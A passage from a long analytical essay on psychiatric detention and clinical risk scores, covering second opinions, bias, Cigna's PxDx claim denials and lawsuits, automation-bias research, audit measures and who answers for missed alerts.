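The study complicates the principle that only a clinician may authorise coercion. A clinician, unlike software, can examine the patient, listen to his objections and explain the decision to a court. But two clinicians can reach opposite conclusions about the same man, and one of them may do him serious harm. One doctor told Welle that he rarely felt certain of his decision after such an examination. Clinician authority is therefore necessary for detention, but it doesn't make a particular detention right.

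Requiring a psychiatrist may not be enough. Psychiatrists in the county detained people less often than other physicians did. Their patients had similar outcomes, but the numbers were too small for a firm comparison.

In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds*, Aftab concludes from the study that doctors should detain someone only if they are certain it is necessary and think other clinicians would agree. He says US clinicians learn the opposite, which is to detain when in doubt.

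A doctor can't easily guess what colleagues would do, but a hospital can have a second doctor examine the patient. Suppose half of all physicians would detain a certain patient. If two must agree independently, the chance of detention falls from 50% to 25%. For a patient whom 98% of physicians would detain, it falls only from 98% to 96%. A second examination therefore mostly protects patients about whom physicians disagree, the group for whom the study found harm. That protection is lost if the second doctor reads the first one's opinion beforehand and goes along with it.

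England and Wales already require two doctors for a detention, and Welle reports that North Carolina does too, within 24 hours. In Florida, a police officer can start a 72-hour hold. Florida detains more than 900 people per 100,000 each year, compared with 307 in Allegheny County, and Welle attributes the higher rate partly to Florida's rules. Trieste, an Italian city known for its community care, detains 8 per 100,000. These places differ in many other ways, so the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from who may authorise a hold.

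A second opinion takes time. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that assessment delays and bed shortages can keep people in emergency departments for long periods. A second doctor would also send home 2 more of every 100 patients in the 98% group, and one of them might die. Hospitals should take these harms seriously, but as a reason to have a second doctor on call at night rather than to rely on one.

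deBoer's broader fear is that politicians will use the study to abandon people who plainly need detention. At present, US policy is moving the other way. *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026) describes how states first narrowed their commitment laws and are now widening them. Wider laws may help some people whom the old criteria excluded, but they are also likely to bring in more judgement calls.

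### Whether a score could make detention more consistent

A risk score looks attractive when what happens to a patient depends on which doctor is available, because the score gives the same result on every shift. Gooding and Maker quote the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, who calls unstructured judgement of risk "notoriously bad, biased, and reflexive". A model can also extract more information from an examination than the examiner does, as in the study of 90,000 patients that Nonacs summarised.

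But consistency is useful only if the decision is right. If a score led every physician in Allegheny County to detain all the judgement-call patients, their decisions would be perfectly consistent, but the study's estimate implies about 10 more deaths for every 1,000 patients detained instead of released. To improve these decisions, a score would have to predict who benefits from detention rather than who is in danger. Emanuel's group tested whether the effect of detention depended on patients' predicted risk, but the results were too noisy to use, so a doctor can't infer from a high score that detention would help.

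Scores can also reproduce bias in past detentions. In England, Black people are detained at four times the rate of white people, and people in the most deprived areas at 3.6 times the rate of those in the least deprived, according to the Care Quality Commission's *People waiting too long for mental health care and becoming more ill* (2026). In Allegheny County, Black people made up about 27% of those examined but 13.5% of the population. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in illness or in access to earlier help. A model that counts past detentions as signs of risk can't separate those causes from prejudice, so it gives a higher score to a patient whom a doctor detained unfairly.

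A model trained to predict detention can look more accurate because doctors see its flags. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom doctors would have detained 20 without seeing the flags. If the flags make doctors more cautious and they detain 40, the positive predictive value rises from 20% to 40% for the same patients. A suicide score can look less accurate than it is, as REACH VET's may have, because a flagged patient counts as a false positive if detention prevents an attempt.

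A high score on file adds to the pressure on doctors to detain a patient. A doctor who releases a high-scoring patient knows that everyone will see the score if the patient dies. If the doctor detains him and he loses his job and his flat, probably nobody will connect those losses with the decision. Aftab, a psychiatrist, says that US doctors often detain people to protect themselves from liability, not because they expect detention to help.

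These objections outweigh the case for consistency, at least until a trial shows that a score can identify patients who benefit from detention. The imagined clinic should not show the score to the doctor who assesses a patient for detention. She still needs the facts behind the score, such as an overdose last month, because she can ask the patient about them.

Hospitals can make decisions more consistent without scoring patients. They can show doctors their own detention rates next to those of colleagues on the same shifts. A physician who detains everyone could then review ten recent cases with a colleague who detains 60%.

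### Models that predict coercion

Some models predict what the authorities will do to a patient. Hudon's model estimates whether Quebec's Superior Court will grant a treatment order in full or only in part. It combines ten hand-written rules with a random forest. Under one rule, a severe diagnosis together with a refusal of treatment makes a full order likely. Hudon trained the model on 70% of a set of 176 judgments from 2024 and tested it on the remaining 53. The model predicted 52 of those correctly (98.1%).

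That figure is much less impressive than it looks. The two most important inputs were, in order, the length of treatment the court granted and the length the psychiatrist requested. Nobody knows the first until the judge has ruled. If the psychiatrist asked for three years and the court granted one, the order is partial, so the model's predictions relied largely on the judgment itself. To be useful before a hearing, the model would need to be tested again without the length granted.

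An accurate forecast of a court's decision would not show that the treatment was justified. Truthout's *Forced Psychiatric Care Can Feel Like a “Forever Sentence,” Victims Say* reports that New York courts denied only 4.4% of more than 36,000 petitions for court-ordered outpatient treatment between 1999 and February 2025. A program that always predicted approval would seldom have been wrong. Yet Nev Jones, an investigator on the state's 2026 evaluation, says that the orders added no benefit over voluntary access to housing and care, and harmed some patients. The state's mental health office stands by its more favourable reading of the same report.

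Hudon presents the model as an exploratory aid to transparency, not a substitute for professional judgement. It could help with auditing, for instance by finding similar cases in which judges ordered very different lengths of treatment. A hospital could also misuse it to learn which applications usually succeed and file more of that kind.

Researchers in Denmark have trained models on hospital records to predict involuntary admission and mechanical restraint, so that staff can try to prevent them. Staff who know early that a patient is heading for a forced admission can offer an extra appointment or write a crisis plan with him while he is well enough to say what he wants. The patient can refuse these offers, just as he can refuse a phone call after a missed visit, so it is acceptable for the score to prompt them.

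An alert that a new patient is likely to be restrained could prevent restraint or provoke it, depending on how staff respond. One nurse might take him somewhere quiet, ask what usually calms him down and make sure that he isn't waiting for a cigarette or a phone charger. Another might bring three colleagues to the door, and the patient might lash out when he sees four people coming at him. The ward should therefore word the alert as a task ("ask what helps when he is upset") and leave out the probability. It should also count restraints among flagged patients and compare them with a ward that has no alerts, since only a comparison can show which effect the alerts have.

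Other proposals are called preventive but involve coercion. Gooding and Maker's chapter describes software that tracks changes in mood from a patient's phone use, voice and movement. In an Austrian study of ten patients, it detected changes with precision and recall of over 97%, but ten patients are far too few to rely on. The chapter also discusses Resnick and Appelbaum, who considered offering such monitoring to offenders with mental illness as an alternative to confinement. Someone who must choose between monitoring and confinement is under threat, so the offer is coercive. Resnick and Appelbaum also expected that police and prosecutors would find the data almost irresistible.

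### What to record before using force

The doctor in the emergency department should write a note before detaining the patient or, if there is no time, as soon as the patient is safe. No trial has tested what such a note should contain. The list below follows from the legal tests and the harms that the Allegheny study found.

1. Who examined the patient, when and where, and who else gave information.
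2. What the patient said and did, in his own words where possible, and which part of the legal test each finding meets.
3. Which voluntary options staff offered, how he responded and why those options would not be enough.
4. What detention should achieve, and what would have to change for him to go home.
5. What he stands to lose, such as a job, a place in a shelter or the care of a child, and who will call his employer or feed his dog.
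6. What the second clinician found, including any disagreement.
7. Whether an alert led to the assessment, and whether either clinician saw the score.
8. What staff told him about the reasons and about how to challenge the decision.

An adequate reason for detention might read: "At 3.10 pm he told me that he intends to kill himself tonight and has what he needs at home. He refused a bed in a crisis house and would not let his brother stay with him." "High suicide risk score, past overdose, unable to guarantee safety" is not adequate, because it would apply just as well on a day when the patient was fine. A colleague can check an entry by crossing out every mention of the score. If what remains doesn't meet the legal test, the patient goes home with an offer of help.

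For forced treatment, the doctor should also record what the patient understands about the treatment and why he refuses it. After a restraint, staff should record what the patient was doing just before it, what they tried first, how long they held him and whether anyone was hurt.

A doctor who decides against detention should write as full a note as for a detention, including the patient's plans for the night and the time of the next contact. If doctors record their reasons only when they detain, the file of a patient who goes home and later dies will contain a high score but no explanation of why the doctor let him go, and the next doctor will be quicker to detain.

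## Keeping human review from becoming a formality

A note like this protects the patient only if the doctor who signs it made the decision, rather than signing because the score is high and the ward staff are waiting.

A person can review an alert without making a real decision, for several reasons. A nurse with 60 alerts and one free hour can't read the patients' notes. If her screen shows only a name and a score, she has nothing to check the score against, even if she has time. She may be unable to refuse, for instance if the software lets her close an alert only by acting on it. Or she may be free to refuse but know that managers will blame her only when she does.

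The best-documented example comes from health insurance, where doctors sign refusals to pay.

### Cigna's PxDx system

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, a US insurer with about 18 million people in its health plans. PxDx compares the test or treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay; it doesn't compute a risk score. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. One said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

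According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to very little work:

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

Reviewing each claim for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

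One patient, a Maryland doctor named Nick van Terheyden, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

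Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and never stops patients from getting care, because the reviews happen after the care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. If the list is right, a doctor who opens the file will seldom change the result, but then the insurer should tell patients that it used a list to decide their claims. Van Terheyden's case also shows that the list can be wrong about a particular patient.

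### The lawsuits

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used its PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also thought a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

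The ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did, because at that stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. The judge also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost their remaining claims because Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not handled their cases and they had none to the contrary. Patients may find it hard to tell whether a person or software denied their claims.

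In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna said that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Another plaintiff left in August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides will argue until March 2027 about whether the remaining two plaintiffs can represent other patients. The court has set the trial for November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut, and the two sets of lawyers are sharing documents and witnesses.

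### What the new laws require

California already allowed only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and *California SB 1120* (2024) added that software may not deny, delay or change care on those grounds. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026 and six that had done so earlier. The table shows what some of these states require before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

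| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| California | A licensed professional reviews and considers the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's circumstances |
| Arizona | A medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Nebraska | AI output is not the sole basis for the denial, and the insurer discloses its use of AI |
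| Iowa | AI may do the first review, but a qualified reviewer makes the denial |
| Georgia (from 2027) | A clinician takes part in the review, and AI does not supersede that clinician's judgement |
| Washington | A licensed professional reviews the same three things as in California, and the insurer reports what share of its denials AI aided |

The Arizona wording comes from the Arizona Legislature, the Nebraska wording from the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and the wording for the last three states from the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

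California's law sets no minimum time for a review and no test of whether one took place. A doctor could glance at a screen for a second and sign a statement that she had considered the patient's history. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, said in KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance* that most of the state laws he had seen require a human to sign off but don't specify what that means, and that people tend to get lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests. A ban on AI as the "sole basis" for a decision has the same weakness as NarxCare's "sole justification" rule, because a reviewer can add one trivial reason of her own.

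Whether a law applies can also depend on how it defines the software it covers. Cigna says its denial process is "not powered by AI", and a list that matches procedures to diagnoses is very simple software. California's law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so this argument wouldn't help an insurer there, but it might in a state whose law mentions only AI.

Many patients fall outside these laws. Most US workers with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely exempts from state insurance rules, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Federal rules entitle these workers to a "full and fair" review, but no guidance explains what that means when AI is involved. The US Department of Labor did bring a case against a claims administrator that it accused of denying claims in bulk without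 individual review. The company settled and set up a fund for patients.

The reporting duties may be more useful than the wording about judgement, because a regulator can act on a rise in denials without proving what a doctor was thinking. Maryland's insurers must tell the state every quarter whether they used AI or other software in their denials, according to the American Medical Association, and a 2026 law lets the state investigate a significant rise in denials.

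### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers usually measure it by giving clinicians wrong advice.

Two experiments from 2023 found large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the first, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. These gaps may somewhat overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions could have raised the higher figures.

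In the other experiment, published in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed hospital clinicians predictions from a model they had deliberately biased. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that pictures explaining the model's predictions did not remove the effect. Telling a nurse why the software flagged a patient therefore may not help her spot a mistake.

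In a newer study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, the same group (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong as a possible solution. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. When the model was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI but only 50% when they saw its prediction.

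A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it didn't mean this. The imagined clinic hides the score from doctors who assess patients for detention, and it should hide it for every patient so that doctors can't infer anything from its absence.

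Effects can be smaller when experts do a familiar task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong suggestion. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but not more frequent.

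In a study of a more advanced system, *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians ranked several AI answers by how much they would rely on them. They ranked 23.9% of one AI agent's wrong answers first. Ranking an answer first is a smaller commitment than treating a patient based on it, so this figure may overstate how often physicians would act on wrong answers on a ward.

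Some evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks suited to their expertise. Clinicians may therefore resist bad advice better at work than the experimental results suggest.

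However, a suicide risk score is harder to check than a mammogram, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is hard to verify.

### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people can't reliably provide this oversight. They follow bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and often can't tell one from the other.

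Green argues that requiring human review also causes harm. An agency can answer any complaint about a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, so the algorithm stays in use. When something goes wrong, the front-line worker takes the blame instead of the officials who chose the tool. Bamboo Health's argument that NarxCare needs no regulation because providers make the decisions fits this description.

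Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He also wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they propose. He thinks the public should then be able to review an agency's justification and reject it.

One reply is that human review often works well enough to be worth having. The pathologists in Rosbach's study made some new mistakes because of the AI, but their estimates improved overall. A requirement for human review also gives patients something to enforce. The California plaintiffs could argue that Cigna had broken a promise only because their plans said a medical director would decide.

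How much Green's objection matters also depends on the action. The imagined clinic can tolerate imperfect review of its calls, but not of detention.

These replies are reasonable, but they don't answer Green's central demand that anyone who relies on human review should first show that it works. A clinic that can't show this shouldn't cite its clinicians as a safeguard.

### Four remedies

**Judging before seeing the score.** The clinician writes down her own estimate of the risk, then looks at the score and may change her mind. Psychologists measure how far people move with a ratio that Rosbach and colleagues also describe:

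weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a psychologist first estimates a patient's risk at 2%, sees a score of 6% and settles on 5%. The weight she gave the score is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, and 1 means she adopted it. People typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, though general practitioners in a study of AI cancer predictions moved 54%. If a clinic's average weight is close to 1, its clinicians are copying the score.

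The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* cites, doctors diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors can therefore judge first and still benefit from the software, but the trial doesn't show that judging first prevents them from following bad advice. Judging first is also only partly possible at a visit, because a pop-up alert already reveals that the score is high. The clinic can at least hide the number until the clinician has recorded her assessment.

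At Vanderbilt, clinicians clicked to say they would assess a patient almost twice as often as their notes contained an assessment. A reason written in the reviewer's own words, such as "He told me he has stopped drinking and is staying with his brother," gives a colleague something to check. No study cited here shows that writing a reason improves the decision, and a busy reviewer can paste the same sentence into every record, so the clinic should search for duplicates.

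The clinic should ask reviewers for a reason both when they follow an alert and when they overrule it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected an AI's mistakes less often when correcting them took extra effort. A form that asks for an explanation only when reviewers disagree therefore pushes them to agree. For the same reason, managers should check as many followed alerts as overruled ones.

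A cap on each reviewer's caseload gives each nurse only as many alerts as she has time to review properly, and any others go to a colleague. Rosbach's results modestly support a cap, since experts in a hurry relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. Other research is mixed, and some studies found that people rely less on automation when time is short. Some limit is necessary regardless, because no one can read a patient's notes in 1.2 seconds.

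The clinic tests reviewers by adding fictional patients to their lists, with errors that a careful reader would catch. One record might have a high score because of an overdose that clearly happened to someone else. Another might have a low score despite a note from last night in which the patient says she wants to die. Staff should know that the lists include test cases but not which ones they are, and the test should end before anyone phones a real person.

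Experiments on automation bias use this method, so it can measure the problem. It is less clear whether it also keeps reviewers alert. With 20 planted cases, 15 is a sensible pass mark. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors on average would fail only about 1% of the time, and one who catches half would pass only about 2% of the time. A test with five cases would be much less reliable.

### The audit sheet

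The clinic then has to check whether the remedies work. Every quarter, someone outside the team that runs the alerts should fill in a sheet like the one below. The numbers are invented. Each alert concerns a different patient, and "overruled" means that a clinician ended contact after assessing the patient.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 380 hours for 800 alerts | 28.5 minutes |
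| Alerts closed in under five minutes, apart from unanswered calls | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| Planted cases caught | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| Alerts overruled | 160 of 800 | 20% |
| Suicide attempts within 90 days after an overruled alert | 4 of 160 | 2.5% |
| Suicide attempts within 90 days after any other alert | 32 of 640 | 5% |
| Detained within 30 days of an alert, group A | 10 of 500 | 2% |
| Detained within 30 days of an alert, group B | 15 of 300 | 5% |
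| Detentions whose recorded grounds fail without the score | 0 of 25 | 0% |

The sheet counts very short reviews as well as the average review time, because an acceptable average can include a nurse who closed 24 alerts in one afternoon. If managers set a target for review time, staff can meet it by leaving a record open while they have lunch, whereas results on the planted cases are harder to fake.

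No particular share of overruled alerts shows that a reviewer is careful, because someone could overrule every fifth alert without reading any of them. A share of zero is more informative. If at least 5% of alerts deserve overruling, a careful reviewer would follow 100 in a row at most 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). It would also be worth checking how carefully the 46 Allegheny County physicians who detained everyone they examined judged each case, though some of them may have seen only a few patients.

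Patients whose alerts clinicians overruled attempted suicide half as often as the others, which suggests that the clinicians were identifying safer patients. If they had chosen at random, about 7 of the 36 attempts would have been in the overruled group, and a count as low as the observed four would occur about one time in eight. The clinic should therefore combine several quarters of data before drawing a conclusion. The calls may also have prevented some attempts among the other patients, in which case the clinicians chose better than the figures suggest.

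But 2.5% is above the clinic's 2% threshold for a phone call, so the clinicians may be ending contact slightly too readily. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.3%, so the clinic can't yet be sure.

**Coercion by group.** Patients in group B were two and a half times as likely to be in detention within a month of an alert. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, but the alerts may not have caused it, since doctors may already have detained group B more often. The clinic needs figures for patients with similar scores before the alerts began. Suppose these were 2% for group A and 3% for group B. The change linked to the alerts is then:

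(5 − 3) − (2 − 2) = 2 percentage points

That is six extra detentions among the 300 patients in group B, too few for a firm statistical conclusion. But two clinicians from outside the team can read all 25 files, and they should do so with the score crossed out and without knowing which group each patient belongs to.

Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for this reading. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the US public insurance for older people, appeal about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance. According to ProPublica, about 80% of the appealed refusals are overturned. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 80% rate can't be applied to the other refusals. An insurer could estimate how many of those were wrong by having outside doctors read a random sample. The clinic should do the same with its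 alerts, because a patient in crisis is even less likely to appeal than someone with an unpaid bill.

### Readings that should stop the programme

The clinic should write down in advance which results will make it switch off the alerts. Otherwise, the team that runs them can explain away each bad quarter. Any one of these should be enough:

1. A clinician detained, restrained or forcibly treated a patient on grounds that fail without the score.
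2. Staff requested a welfare check, or refused a patient treatment, because of the score alone.
3. Reviewers caught fewer than 15 of 20 planted cases.
4. Reviewers closed more than a tenth of alerts in under five minutes, apart from unanswered calls.
5. Detentions in one group have risen since the alerts began, and the files don't explain why.

A single case is enough for the first two because the programme's whole justification is that a score never leads to force or loss of care by itself. The limits in the next two are judgements, and a clinic could reasonably choose others as long as it does so before seeing the results. For the last, the clinic shouldn't wait for statistical significance. Detention is rare, so reaching it could take years, and patients would keep losing their freedom in the meantime.

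In the invented quarter, the clinic passes the first four tests. The fifth depends on what the outside clinicians find in group B's files. If they find clear grounds in every file, the alerts continue. If they can't explain the increase, the alerts stop until the clinic finds the cause.

Switching off the alerts must not reduce anyone's care. Nurses still make every call they have promised, patients keep their appointments, and clinicians continue to add people to the worklist by hand. The clinic restarts the alerts only after it has fixed the cause and reviewers have passed a test on a new set of planted cases.

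## Assigning responsibility

Unless a clinic decides beforehand who should call a flagged patient, an audit can show that nobody called but not who should have. Many health systems say only that their clinicians remain responsible for clinical decisions. Smith reported that VA said this in early 2026, after its Inspector General warned that VHA had no formal way to identify and resolve the risks of generative AI in clinical care. In its reply, VA addressed who decides about a patient but not who deals with a faulty tool, which was the Inspector General's concern.

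A clinic has to settle four questions separately. Here, to "answer" for something means to explain it to the patient, put it right and accept the consequences of any fault.

| Question | Who answers at the imagined clinic |
|---|---|
| Who decides on an action? | The person whom the clinic has authorised, such as a nurse for a call or a senior clinician for a welfare check |
| Who answers if the action does harm? | That person for the judgement, and the clinic's director for the rule that the person followed |
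| Who answers if staff ignore an alert? | The alert's named owner, if the owner was on duty and had time to act; otherwise the manager who runs the list |
| Who answers for the tool and its threshold? | The medical director who approved them, and the vendor for faults in the software |

The rule behind the table is that people answer for what they could have changed.

### A patient nobody called

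A patient with a 4% predicted chance of attempting suicide within 90 days misses his visit. The software puts him on the worklist, and a nurse should call him the same day, but nobody does. Eleven days later he attempts suicide and survives, and his sister asks the clinic why nobody called.

The nurse is responsible for the delay if she saw the alert, had a free hour and left the call for another day. If she spent the afternoon with someone in immediate danger, she chose well, though she should have passed the call to her deputy. If she was at home with flu, she is not responsible, even though the entry has her name on it.

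In that case the sister should talk to the manager, who is responsible for a rota with no deputy, or for giving one nurse 60 alerts and an hour to deal with them. If the manager asked for a second nurse and the hospital refused, the hospital's executives are responsible, because they accepted an alert threshold without paying for the staff hours it requires.

The vendor is responsible if a software update stopped alerts from reaching the list. The hospital may share the fault, since somebody there should have noticed that the list had been empty for three days. Several of these failures can happen together, and each party is then responsible for a different one.

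A court may not help this patient even if the fault is obvious. In a negligence claim, he would generally have to prove that the missed call more likely than not caused his injury. The clinic's threshold for calls assumes that a call prevents 5% of attempts, so he would probably have made the attempt anyway. Suppose the clinic fails to call 1,000 patients like him:

1,000 × 0.04 = 40 attempts

40 × 0.05 = 2 attempts that calls would have prevented

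The missed calls harmed two of the 40 people, but none of the 40 could prove they were one of the two. A patient who had told the clinic about a plan might have a stronger case. The threat of a lawsuit from the others gives the clinic little reason to make the calls, so someone inside the clinic has to answer for every missed call, whether or not harm follows.

Staff can also close a case for the wrong reason. The VA Office of Inspector General (2024) described a patient whom a suicide prevention team twice failed to reach in the month after discharge. The team concluded that the patient's risk had fallen and removed the high-risk flag, so it could no longer prompt anyone to try again.

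### Blaming the nearest person

If the patient had died, people would probably have blamed the nurse first. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

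Elish's examples are well-known accidents, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, when a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and the operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

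In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish also discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Brand notes in *How to adopt AI responsibly in your clinical practice* (2026) that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three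 years' probation.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer took the blame. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't have known the machine was failing, and that investigators had traced the fault to the software before most people heard about the accidents.

A nurse who misses a call has neither of these protections. If the patient dies, the family learns at once, and the dated alert proves that the clinic had a warning. The patient's record won't show that the threshold produced more alerts than the staff could handle.

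Elish studied how people, rather than courts, assign blame, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. The operators in these accidents also made mistakes. Elish's argument is a good reason to find out how much control the nurse had before blaming her, but it doesn't excuse a nurse who had time to call and didn't.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

In a related argument, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability under English law, as a heat sink draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Lawton, a doctor who leads on clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, declared an interest because he could bear such liability himself.

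A negligence claim against a clinician is cheaper and easier to prove than a product liability claim against a software company, so clinicians risk being the ones patients sue. To win a product liability claim, a patient has to find and prove a defect in a system that even experts may not understand. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 also doesn't seem to cover software supplied without hardware. The hospital usually pays as the clinician's employer, but it is vicariously liable only if the clinician was at fault. It could try to recover some of the money from the software company, unless their contract rules that out.

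For an employed nurse, the danger is therefore more a finding of negligence than a ruinous bill. Lawton's group adds that clinicians involved in such incidents can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress, and that errors nobody can explain are hard to learn from.

Doctors may still be liable if they ignore the software. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that they could face a claim either for following bad advice from AI or for rejecting good advice. CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes a draft statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, which said that professionals can breach their duty by not using AI where a reasonable colleague would have used it. In the United States, researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas also think that AI could increase doctors' legal risk, according to Medical Economics'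 *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025).

No one knows how many clinicians this will affect. Medical Protection's two case studies are hypothetical, and it expects to wait years to learn how many claims arise from the current growth in AI use. It defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability from doctors to others.

Lawton and colleagues suggest building software that gives clinicians information instead of recommendations, so that the clinician and the patient decide together. This would help with choosing a drug, but it does less for a suicide risk score, which is already only a number. The nurse's exposure to liability comes from the clinic's instruction to call a patient with that score the same day.

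### When nobody has to answer

Moving blame away from the nurse creates a different risk, because if the nurse, the manager, the hospital and the vendor share responsibility for the same missed call, each can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. Elish notes that Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example, because so many programmers and executives had worked on it that it was hard to see what key individuals were responsible for.

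VHA had this problem with a questionnaire. Its staff are supposed to screen every patient for suicide risk once a year with the Columbia scale, and a clinician must evaluate anyone who screens positive, normally the same day. VA OIG's *Inadequate Staff Training and Lack of Oversight* (2024) found that in the 2023 fiscal year staff screened only 55% of patients as required and evaluated 82% of those who screened positive on time. The 82% looks respectable only because it leaves out patients whom nobody screened. If those patients were equally likely to be at risk, the share of at-risk patients who got a timely evaluation was much lower:

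0.55 × 0.82 = 0.45, or 45%

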